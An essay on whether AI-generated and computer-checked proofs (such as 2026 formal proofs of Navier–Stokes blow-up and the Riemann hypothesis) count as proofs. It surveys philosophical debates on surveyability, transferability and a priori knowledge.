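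People can explain the method, the encoding and some of the reasons why the computation ran so fast. They can also restate the theorem to narrow down what remains unexplained. The number 7,825 is the largest member of exactly seven triples, including (625; 7,800; 7,825) and (5,180; 5,865; 7,825). A valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers can therefore be extended to 7,825 unless the two smaller numbers are both red in one of these triples and both blue in another. The theorem means that every valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers contains such a red pair and such a blue pair. Nobody knows why this becomes unavoidable at that point and not a thousand numbers earlier or later.

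### What changed in 2026

Gamburd ranks proofs on a staircase by how much of each proof a person has followed, and holds that on every step before September 2026 somebody still understood why the theorem was true. This overstates what people understood about the results of computer searches. Lam and Heule each knew why their method had to settle the question, but neither knew why the answer came out as it did. It is safer to say that in all these cases people had devised the argument and could explain how it worked, and the computer carried out steps they had specified. These are computer-assisted proofs, as distinct from machine-generated proofs, in which an AI system has found most of the argument itself.

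A machine-generated proof can be short and easy to follow. In July 2026, days before the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about systems of polynomials. According to Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, the counterexample was short enough for a tweet, and checking one of this kind requires only algebra. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, nevertheless told the congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Two months later, AI systems were producing arguments that were much harder to understand.

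### The Navier–Stokes proof of 8 September

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force. The second equation expresses the fact that the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's problem is whether a motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether the speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a blow-up or singularity. The official description offers four statements, any one of which would settle the problem. Statements A and B say that smooth motion continues for ever, and C and D say that it can break down.

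Statements C and D of the Clay problem allow an outside force but require it to stay smooth, which makes blow-up harder to produce than it looks. For almost any motion u, however violent, one can calculate from the equation the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite along with the speed. For the force to stay smooth, the terms for acceleration, momentum, pressure and viscosity must each grow without limit and yet cancel so exactly that what remains is smooth.

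OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches. Its core shrinks and speeds up until the speed becomes infinite, while the energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D of the problem, but it does not decide whether a fluid can break down in the same way with no force acting on it.

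The approach came from Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They worked with pencil and paper, while most specialists had been looking for singularities with computer simulations whose errors they could control. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, they built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combined them into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the combined force was not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

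OpenAI started its attempt on 1 September, after its staff heard rumours that someone else had solved two of the prize problems. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of AI agents, which could run programs, search a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. About 100 agents solved a blow-up problem for the Euler equations in some 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. They used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to other groups. They also switched to a newer version of the model when it became available. The group that succeeded, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. By then the agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages about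 this problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

So people chose the problem, divided up the work and decided which results to share, but according to OpenAI the later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. The written proof is 166 pages long. Another model, GPT‑6 Astra, took 17 hours to formalize it in 616,000 lines of Lean, about ten times the length of Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the proof. The estimate uses an old rule of thumb that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a week to formalize, and assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as long. The factor of twenty is a guess, but even without it the job would take one person more than three years.

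A closely related project shows how much depends on having someone who can explain the argument. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published results on the forced Euler equations that he had obtained with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and several AI models. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop". But the two had worked on the problem for a year, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Nobody could do the same for OpenAI's proof when it came out.

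Mathematicians accepted the Navier–Stokes result mainly because Lean had checked it, though people still had to compare the formal statement with the official one. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and the Clay Institute said within days that it was considering announcing that the problem had "apparently been settled". Gamburd thinks that a person could probably read the 166 pages. He expects later proofs to be harder to read, because training rewards models for proofs that the checker accepts, whether or not they are readable.

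### The 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and most of the results had taken roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Navier–Stokes effort had used thousands of agents and repeated guidance from staff, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt.

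Nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts before the release. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors and that the amount of checking varied (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). A reader can therefore rely on the kernel for some manuscripts but needs an ordinary referee for the rest. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI described the release as "The beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

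Here the obstacle is the number of proofs. A single manuscript may be quite readable, and many have gone unread, probably because nobody has had the time.

### The Riemann proof of 20 November

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For large enough s this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it can be extended to nearly all complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to a statement about how evenly the primes are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates this number with an error of at most about 1.1 million.

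On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. In a short accompanying note, Alpöge writes that he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the search to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

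The argument builds on work by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new proof for cases of a similar hypothesis about equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation does not have too many solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions. If it is zero m times over at each of N solutions, then N is at most d/m, so for a given d, a larger m gives a stronger bound.

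The obstacle for ordinary whole numbers is that one recognises a repeated zero by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zero with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another of a different kind. Each lift partly serves the purpose of a repeated zero. Alpöge says Claude's most astonishing suggestion was to use a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the whole numbers up to X, which means a million lifts for numbers up to a trillion.

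Alpöge writes that he has little mastery of the higher-dimensional theory on which the later steps depend. Where Claude was the expert, he paraphrases a machine summary that he warns "might make zero sense". He intends to learn the argument, write it up properly and lecture on it, and he expects others to shorten it soon. Hales and Ferguson could explain their plan on the day they announced it, whereas Alpöge could explain only where the plan for this proof had started and why he thought it would work.

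Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. In the note he wrote that posting a huge unreadable document would be inappropriate, and he added in a footnote that he had "hit 250,000+ pages". Many reports repeated the number, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives it as the reason for publishing only code. On 23 November Alpöge wrote on X that the figure had been a joke, and that he had let the proof grow long because he could not produce anything readable anyway. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes this post and then puts the paper at 60,000 pages without giving a source. Neither page count is a reliable measure of the proof. The line count is accurate but overstates the proof's difficulty, since Imperatrice (2026), in *« C’était une blague »*, reports that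 Alpöge himself called the code full of rubbish. Ten days after the release, Lausson (2026), in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*, described a 43-page version in ordinary mathematical language, written with Google's Gemini, that no mathematician had yet reviewed.

None of this delayed acceptance. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers had checked the statement and the code. They also looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Torres reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes had predicted in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

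On the day of the announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a human-written proof of the same hypothesis in ordinary mathematical language. According to Landymore, Masullo had worked on the problem for over a decade and said that Anthropic's announcement had forced him to release the draft early. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours. Mathematicians believed the announced proof, which they could not read, but did not know whether to believe Masullo's, although it was readable.

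### The cases side by side

| Proof | Size | The computer's part | What people could explain when it appeared | Grounds for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite simple groups (announced early 1980s, gap closed 2004) | 10,000–20,000 pages | Constructing some sporadic groups | The plan, and each part by its specialists | Trust among specialists |
| No plane of order 10 (1989) | About 2,000 hours of computing | Searching all cases | The method, but not why there is no plane | Trust in the program, later repeat searches |
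| Kepler conjecture (1998) | About 250 pages, 3 gigabytes | Eliminating about 5,000 networks, checking inequalities | The plan | Referees "99 percent certain", then a formal proof in 2014 |
| Pythagorean triples (2016) | 200 terabytes | Searching all cases | The method, but not why it fails at 7,825 | A separate checking program |
| Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | 166 pages, 616,000 lines of Lean | Finding, writing and formalizing the argument | The human programme behind it | Lean |
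| OpenAI's October results (2026) | 722 manuscripts | Finding and writing the arguments | Varies | Lean for some, ordinary review for the rest |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | 17 million lines of Lean | Finding much of the argument, formalizing it | The starting ideas | Lean, with several independent checkers |

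## The view that a proof must be one a human can survey

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof because programs had checked it, although nobody could follow the argument. Some philosophers think this affects whether it is a proof at all, because they hold that a human must be able to survey a proof. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote about it around 1939, before anyone had used a computer to prove a theorem.

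### Recognising the same proof

One part of Wittgenstein's posthumously published notes, *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, opens with the demand that a proof be *übersichtlich*, translated as "perspicuous" or "surveyable". Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, quote his explanation: "Only a structure whose reproduction is an easy task is called a 'proof'." On this view, people must be able to tell for certain whether two copies are of the same proof. The copies may differ in handwriting or ink colour, but they must agree in whatever is essential to the proof.

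On this view, a proof must be easy to copy correctly. As Enayat points out, it need not be short or easy to understand, and a reader need not take it in at once. Feit and Thompson's 255-page proof in group theory is very hard to understand, but a trained reader can compare two copies, notice that one is missing a minus sign and see that the sign matters.

Wittgenstein cared about copying because he separated proofs from experiments. Someone who weighs a stone twice and gets different results has still done the same experiment twice, but someone who multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 408 and then 418 has not done the same calculation twice. One attempt contained a mistake, and the result is part of what makes it that calculation. Secco and Pereira set out a 1992 reading of Wittgenstein by the philosopher Shelley Stillwell, who adds that people can carry out a proof in imagination but not an experiment,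 because an experiment depends on what the material does. On this view a proof sets a standard for doing something correctly, and a standard is useful only if people can recognise when they have met it.

In the same notes, Wittgenstein considered formal proofs that grow too long. In the logical notation of Whitehead and Russell, the formula for a number contains roughly as many symbols as the number has units, so a sum of two numbers in the millions needs a formula with millions of symbols. Nobody can see whether such a formula has the right number of symbols. A person would have to count them, using the ordinary numerals that the formula was supposed to justify. Wittgenstein concluded that the short sum in ordinary numerals is what convinces us. This is a strong point against treating an enormous formal derivation as the real proof and everything readable as a summary of it. People who believe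 a theorem because of a list of 65 million clauses have been persuaded by an argument, short enough to read, that the checking program is sound.

But if easy reproduction is all that matters, most computer proofs qualify. A computer can copy a 200-terabyte file exactly and compare the copy with the original more reliably than a person can compare two pages. Kenneth Appel similarly argued in 1984 that a proof containing a long calculation is "easily replicable", because a doubtful reader could write a separate program, type in the same numbers and run it. To exclude computer proofs, a follower of Wittgenstein has to add that people themselves must recognise the copy as the same proof, which Wittgenstein took for granted because in 1939 only people could do it.

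### Shanker's conclusion that there is no proof

In 1987 the philosopher Stuart Shanker used Wittgenstein's distinction to argue that Appel and Haken had an empirical solution to the four-colour problem, which in his view is a different kind of thing from a proof of the theorem. He held that a proof must let the reader grasp the rule connecting its steps, much as 2, 4, 6, 8 lets a reader grasp how to continue the series. He objected that Appel and Haken's readers got only a description of a set of configurations and of what the computer had done with them.

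Secco and Pereira reply on Wittgenstein's own terms that a description of a procedure can also serve as a rule for carrying it out. Someone who has read how to test one configuration for reducibility knows how to test the next. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction that O. Bradley Bassler drew in 2006. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if a person can understand why steps of this kind are enough to prove the theorem. People cannot survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof locally, but they can survey the whole proof globally.

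This reply succeeds against Shanker. Appel and Haken's readers could see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations settles the matter, and they could have tested any one configuration by hand, though a hard one would have taken five years. The reply does much less to defend the Riemann proof. When Alpöge released it, even he had little mastery of the theory behind the later steps, so nobody could explain why those particular steps were enough. People could still grasp the rules of Lean and see that anything Lean accepts must follow from its axioms. But those rules give the same guarantee for every theorem. If grasping them counted as global surveyability, the requirement would exclude no formal proof.

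### Tymoczko's argument

Most of the later debate responds to Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 paper "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance". Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if a mathematician can look through it and thereby come to know the theorem, so that the proof "needs nothing outside of itself to be convincing". Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

1. Mathematicians have traditionally taken proofs to be convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
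2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalizable, but nobody can survey it, because a lifetime is too short to check the computer's part.
3. People believe the computer's part because they trust the machine. Tymoczko wrote that this trust rests on "a complex set of empirical factors", such as what people know about the hardware and the programs. Using the computer therefore brings an experiment into mathematics.
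4. So either nobody has proved the four-colour theorem, or the concept of proof has changed to let experiments in.

Tymoczko chose to say that the concept of proof had changed. He accepted the four-colour theorem and thought mathematicians were right to do so, though some of his critics wrote as if he had rejected it. He wrote that the theorem was the first mathematical proposition that people knew a posteriori, so philosophers would have to revise four common beliefs: that people know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs whereas natural science uses experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

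The argument is less clear than the list suggests, because Tymoczko used "survey" in several senses. Secco and Pereira find that he sometimes meant seeing the whole proof at a glance and sometimes checking it step by step. Hardly any long proof can be seen at a glance, so the four-colour proof is not new in that sense. His argument therefore needs the step-by-step sense, in which nobody had surveyed the computer's work. He admitted that a complete printout would not have been much use to mathematicians.

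### Simon says

In *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, starts from the same three features of proof as Tymoczko but objects that mathematicians already trust each other. He writes that they now depend on tens of thousands of pages by other people, and asks why they should not trust some software too.

Tymoczko had anticipated this with a story about Mars. Martian mathematics developed much like ours until a genius named Simon appeared. Simon proved many new results in the usual way, but then began to justify some steps by reporting that the proof was too long to include and that he had checked it himself. At first he did this only for lemmas that involved many cases, but later also for more abstract lemmas and whole theorems. Other Martians could sometimes prove these results themselves, but not always. Simon's prestige was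 so great that they accepted everything, and their textbooks justified these results with the words "Simon says".

Tymoczko thought that Martian mathematics under Simon was no longer a legitimate continuation of mathematics. Yet "by computer" fills a gap in the four-colour proof exactly as "Simon says" fills one on Mars. Anyone who accepts the computer but rejects Simon has to point to a difference. The obvious one is that people have good evidence that computers are reliable, whereas the Martians had only Simon's reputation. But that evidence comes from experience, so anyone who gives this answer grants that the theorem rests partly on experience.

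The story works well against the argument that people trust experts anyway, because group theorists published their thousands of pages and a sceptic could look up any step, whereas Simon published nothing. It works less well against the proofs of 2026. Suppose Simon had left notebooks that no Martian could understand, but in which a simple machine could check every line. The Martians would then need to trust only the machine. The Riemann proof is in the same position. Nobody accepted it on Claude's word, and it would be no less certain if Claude had a long record of mistakes.

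### Teller's reply

Paul Teller answered Tymoczko in 1980 by distinguishing a proof from the work of finding out that it is one. People survey proofs to check that no step has gone wrong. If they can't survey one, they may reasonably doubt that it is correct, but a proof doesn't have to be surveyable. If a computer uses the same methods as people, Teller wrote, what it produces is "a proof in our old sense". Likewise, if he could not follow a good mathematician's proof, that would not make it a proof in some other sense.

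This reply seems to succeed against the claim that the concept of proof has changed. The four-colour proof uses the same kind of case analysis as older proofs, and Gonthier later showed that all of it fits into a formal system. Tymoczko himself granted that it could be formalized. The change in 1976 was in how people checked the proof.

The reply doesn't answer Tymoczko's claim about knowledge. Even if an argument can be a proof without anyone checking it, people who have checked it by an empirical method have partly empirical knowledge of the theorem. In 2008 the logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but denied that this makes the theorem less certain, since a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. Tymoczko had treated the loss of a priori knowledge and the loss of special certainty as parts of one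 change, and Prawitz showed that the first can happen without the second.

Teller's reply is also weaker against Wittgenstein than against Tymoczko. It assumes that a string of inferences can be a proof whether or not people could ever use it as one, which a follower of Wittgenstein denies. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, give a reason to take this denial seriously. Logicians designed formal systems to capture the arguments that mathematicians already found convincing. If so, a formal proof counts as a proof because it resembles what people were doing, and an informal proof does not get its value from a formal one behind it. But even if the informal notion came first, that does not show that an argument that follows the same rules stops being a proof when it is too long for any person to manage.

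### Pencils, paper and experience

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, argued that computers had not introduced experience into mathematics, because every calculation relies on it. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 form fifty pairs that each add up to 101, so their sum is 50 times 101, or 5,050. A person who works this out on paper is convinced only if they believe that they made no mistake and that the number at the bottom of the page is the one they obtained. Both beliefs are about what happened on a particular piece of paper. If relying on experience in this way makes a computer's calculation an experiment, it makes a calculation on paper one too.

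This refutes Tymoczko's claim that the four-colour theorem was the first of its kind. The claim was doubtful anyway. In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke had described someone who believes that a number is prime because a computer reported it. That person's belief is a posteriori, since it relies on the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, although someone else could do the calculation and know it a priori.

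But Detlefsen and Luker win this point by making the empirical element much larger. If they are right, people know most theorems whose proofs contain calculations partly through experience, which will not reassure a reader worried by Tymoczko's conclusion. Stillwell tried to defend Wittgenstein against them by distinguishing the marks on a page from the method they illustrate. People need some particular marks to learn a proof, but their conviction that the method proves the theorem is not a belief about those marks. That is plausible for the pairing argument, which a reader can grasp once and use for any number. The distinction is harder to apply to two thousand configurations, where the method only reduces the theorem to checks that somebody or something still has to carry out.

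Calculations on paper and by computer also differ in practice. Someone who suspects a slip in a calculation on paper can look at the line and see it, but someone who suspects one in 1,200 hours of computing normally has to run another program. Detlefsen and Luker show that this difference does not separate a priori from empirical knowledge, but not that it is unimportant, and later defenders of surveyability build on it.

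### Between a conjecture and a theorem

Swart (1980), the graph theorist who had pointed out that computers do not get tired, held instead that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people arrive at them. As a claim about truths, this is compatible with Tymoczko's view of how people came to know one of them. Kripke's prime number example shows that a person can learn from a machine, and so through experience, something that someone could also work out by reasoning alone.

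Swart also saw no sharp break between computer proofs and older proofs by cases. He described a proof by cases as having three parts. The mathematician shows that the theorem holds if every case on a certain list has some property, draws up the complete list, and then confirms that each case has the property. The list may be short enough to check in one's head or so long that only a computer can check it. Swart added that if the four-colour proof explains nothing, neither does any other proof by cases. Tymoczko could answer that a difference of degree is still a difference, just as bald people differ from others even though no exact number of hairs separates the two groups.

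Swart proposed a category between conjecture and theorem for results that people have checked as well as they can but not well enough. He called these results agnograms, because one has to remain somewhat agnostic about them. The idea fits the Kepler conjecture between 1998 and 2014, when the referees were 99 percent certain of the proof, and Lam's search for a plane of order 10, which Lam called experimental. The category allows mathematicians to record doubt about a result without redefining proof.

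However, the category depends on how well people have checked a result, not on whether anyone can read the proof. The four-colour theorem has not belonged in it since Gonthier's formalization. The Riemann hypothesis, which several independent checkers confirmed within days, would hardly have entered it, while Masullo's readable 940-page proof of the same statement would probably not qualify. Swart's proposal therefore helps people who worry that unsurveyable proofs may be wrong, but not those who think humans must be able to read a proof even when it is certainly right.

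### Fallis's challenge

In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), Don Fallis questioned whether people have any good reason to insist on deductive proof. He looked for an aim that would explain why mathematicians use nothing else to establish a theorem. His main example was a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980.

To test whether a large number n is prime, one picks a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation with it. A prime n always passes, while a composite n passes for at most a quarter of the smaller numbers. So if one picks k numbers independently, a composite n passes every time with a probability of at most 1/4ᵏ. How sure one should be that n is prime also depends on how likely that seemed beforehand. Somebody who thought the odds were a thousand to one against, and who sees n pass twenty tests, should put the chance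 that n is composite at less than one in a billion.

Mathematicians do not accept twenty such tests as a proof that n is prime, although they accept the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which almost certainly contains some invalid steps. Fallis argued that certainty cannot be the reason, because a very long proof is less certain than the result of twenty tests. Published proofs also often leave out steps, some of which nobody has ever written down, so mathematicians cannot justify the distinction by saying that a deductive proof without mistakes is certain while the test can go wrong by bad luck alone. Nor can the reason be that proofs give a priori knowledge, since a person who checks a long proof relies on a written record of it. Fallis concluded that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to draw the line where they do.

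### Easwaran's transferable proofs

Kenny Easwaran accepted all of this for the sake of argument and proposed a different reason in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). He called a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of the theorem just by considering each step of the proof. He took the term from Rabin, who had suggested in 2005 that probabilistic proofs lack this property but had not defined it clearly.

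Suppose an author tests whether a number is prime using a hundred random choices and publishes the hundred calculations. A reader can confirm every one of them and still have no reason to believe that the number is prime. If it is not prime, as many as a quarter of the smaller numbers may let it pass, so a dishonest author could look for a hundred of these. The author knows that the choices were random, but the reader has to take the author's word for it. Agreeing in advance on a fixed list of choices does not always help, since the author may be free to look for a number that passes with that list. With a deductive proof, the reader doesn't need to know where the steps came from or whether the author is honest.

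Mathematicians have a reason to want transferable proofs, since even an outstanding expert's judgement can be unreliable about particular facts. Easwaran quotes a friend's description of the model theorist Boris Zilber as "everywhere locally wrong but globally right", because Zilber's conjectures had turned out to be false but had led people to the right questions. If all published proofs are transferable, the community can check them again when its standards change, and nobody needs special authority. A mathematician working alone would gain nothing from this, so transferability is a virtue of a shared practice.

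Transferability is a less demanding form of surveyability than Tymoczko's, and it avoids some of the problems with his. It does not require one person to go through the whole proof. A topologist may use a theorem from algebra on trust, as long as no particular step has to be taken on trust. The proof of the classification is therefore transferable, although nobody has read all of it. Easwaran treats computer proofs as a borderline case, and points out that mathematicians do too. They are transferable in principle, because the reader can study the code and run the same program, but the reader still relies on a machine to get through the steps.

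He also explains better than Tymoczko how computing differs from an experiment. Fallis had discussed a method that uses strands of DNA to find out whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once. The intermediate stages of that method are chemical reactions, and none of them is an inference. When a computer proves a theorem, the intermediate stages often represent statements that follow from earlier ones, and a sceptic can check any stage. On this account, a long formal proof belongs with proofs rather than experiments, even if nobody reads it.

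Against Easwaran, Jackson (2009) argued in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that probabilistic proofs are also transferable on any suitable definition, since a reader can choose fresh random numbers and repeat the test without trusting anybody. Easwaran had already replied that the reader would then be going through different steps, so the author is passing on a recipe for getting evidence, as in natural science. But the reader ends up just as convinced and just as independent of the author. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2011), Fallis granted that his earlier work had overlooked the aims of the community, but he denied that transferability explains why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Easwaran offered transferability only as a description of what mathematicians accept, and left open whether they ought to insist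 on it.

The view has a problem even as a description of mathematical practice. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, notes a tension between the demand for transferability and the fact that some acceptable proofs contain real mistakes that experts can fix. An expert who considers each step of such a proof carefully should stop at the mistake and remain unconvinced. Appel and Haken's published proof contained the error that Schmidt found, so on a strict reading it was not transferable, even in the part that people had written by hand. Mathematicians seem to have relied on their confidence that the method would survive the error, and that confidence goes beyond the steps on the page.

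### The Riemann proof as testimony

In December 2026, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede applied this line of thought to the newest proofs. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because proofs give them reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on someone else's word. In practice everyone trusts colleagues, but in principle anyone with the training can check a proof alone. This requires a proof to be intelligible and shareable. They admit that ordinary proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, but experts can still check these proofs because they understand them.

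In practice, nobody gets reasons of this kind from seventeen million lines of Lean. At one line a minute, a person working two thousand hours a year would need about 140 years to read them, and could read a line without understanding what it contributes. People who believe the theorem because of this code are trusting a report. By contrast, every part of the classification of finite simple groups has convinced some expert by its content.

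Trusting a proof checker may not be a case of relying on testimony. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading the formal proofs that OpenAI released in October and checking them on his own computer, though he admits that he understood none of them. He did not have to take the word of OpenAI or of any mathematician, but he did have to trust the checking software and, for what the theorems mean, whoever had compared the formal statements with the originals. Simon's Martians could do nothing like this. Someone in McBurnett's position has better reasons to believe the theorems than someone who has only heard the news, but those reasons still do not come from the argument itself.

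Teller's reply leaves this form of the view largely intact. He could insist that the Riemann proof is a proof because its steps are valid, and De Toffoli and Duede could let him call it one. They would still be right that it gives its audience a different kind of reason from the one proofs used to give. Detlefsen and Luker's reply is a stronger objection, because a person who checks a long proof alone also relies on memory and on marks on paper. It weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it, since trusting one's own notes on an argument one has followed is different from trusting a verdict on an argument one has not followed. Some philosophers reject the starting point. Tyler Burge has argued that people can gain a priori knowledge through a computer, and Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord have argued that a formally checked proof gives grounds as good as any a human reader could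 have.

The introduction to the article by De Toffoli and Duede goes beyond surveyability and requires a proof to give people insight and understanding. McCune used OTTER to find a proof that a single equation is enough to define a group. A patient reader could break that proof down, check each small step and believe the result without trusting anyone, and still have no idea why it is true. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard's comment on the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". If somebody shortened Alpöge's proof until one person could check all of it, it would provide the non-testimonial reasons De Toffoli and Duede ask for, but it might still not give Buzzard an explanation.

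## The view that a correctly checked proof is a proof, whoever can read it

People who defend the Riemann proof can agree with Buzzard that nobody knows why the theorem is true. They hold that Alpöge and Claude still proved it, because a formal proof that passes a correct check is a proof even if nobody can read it. They argue from a widely held account of what makes ordinary, readable proofs good.

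### What stands behind an informal proof

According to what philosophers call the standard view, an informal proof is rigorous if somebody could turn it into a formal one. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes a well-known statement of this view by Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of mostly French mathematicians. Bourbaki wrote that, in practice, a mathematician takes a proof to the point where experience suggests that putting it into a formal language would be "no more than an exercise of patience".

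This was too optimistic, since Hales's team spent eleven years on Flyspeck. Nesterov recalls a similar mistake by John von Neumann, who expected programmers to be low-skilled workers because he thought that turning instructions into machine code was purely mechanical. But the standard view does not require formalization to be easy. Weatherall and Wolfson, who reject the view, quote the logician Jeremy Avigad's careful version of it. He holds that a statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal proof, and that judging an informal proof correct amounts to judging that such a formal proof exists. He allows that producing the formal proof may involve filling gaps and correcting mistakes.

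In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed a version that requires even less of the informal proof. On his derivation-indicator view, an informal proof only has to convince other mathematicians that a formal proof, which he calls a derivation, exists. It need not contain the derivation in shortened form. Azzouni wanted to explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs work, although they write them in ordinary language and no machine could check them as they stand. If every good informal proof indicates a derivation, the agreement is no surprise, because whether a derivation follows the rules is not a matter of opinion. The explanation also does not require mathematicians to have special access to abstract objects.

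If Azzouni is right that an informal proof is a sign that a formal proof exists, it would be odd to accept informal proofs but reject a formal proof that has been checked.

Nesterov's comparison with computer programs supports the same conclusion. Church and Turing defined computation by machine at about the time Hilbert defined formal proof. Nobody asks whether a person understands a program before calling it a program. A neural network that beats grandmasters at chess is a program, although nobody can tell from the numbers inside it what it has learned about chess. By the same reasoning, a list of statements that meets Hilbert's definition is a proof, whether or not anyone understands it. The comparison shows that Hilbert's definition is workable, but it leaves open whether people want more from a proof than from a chess program, which only has to win.

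### Relying on a machine without reasoning about it

Hilbert's definition can settle whether a proof exists, but not whether anyone knows the theorem because of it. Tymoczko had treated the reliability of computers as an extra premise, which only experience can support. In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge denied that people need such a premise.

Burge compared computers with memory. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey illustrate the comparison with someone who, halfway through a long proof, remembers having already proved a lemma and carries on. The memory may be mistaken, but its reliability is not a step in the proof, and mathematicians don't include it as one in their papers. The person infers the next step from the lemma and the reasoning behind it, which memory has kept available.

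This draws on Burge's distinction between two ways of having a right to a belief. A person has a justification if the belief rests on a reason. An entitlement is a right to rely on something, such as eyesight or memory, without having a reason to or even the concepts to state one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives the example of children, who have a right to believe what they see although they could not explain why perception is trustworthy. Certain facts have to hold, such as that the child's eyes work. Begby, in *Cognition through Understanding*, describes Burge as holding that these facts help make the entitlement possible but are not part of what supports the belief. A reason for doubt can cancel the entitlement.

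Burge had already extended this to other people. In 1993 he proposed the Acceptance Principle, which says that a person may accept something that is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He argued that intelligible speech or writing is a sign of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that one can rely on rational sources to present the truth unless something interferes. He then applied the idea to the printouts of Appel and Haken's program. These too were intelligible and presented as true, and they came from reasoning that people had built into the machine, so Appel and Haken had a right to accept them without first arguing that computers are reliable. They did test the program, but on this account the tests showed that the machine could carry out their reasoning for them, without becoming a premise of the theorem. The right covers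 only the program's result, that the configurations passed, and human mathematics had to supply the rest of the proof.

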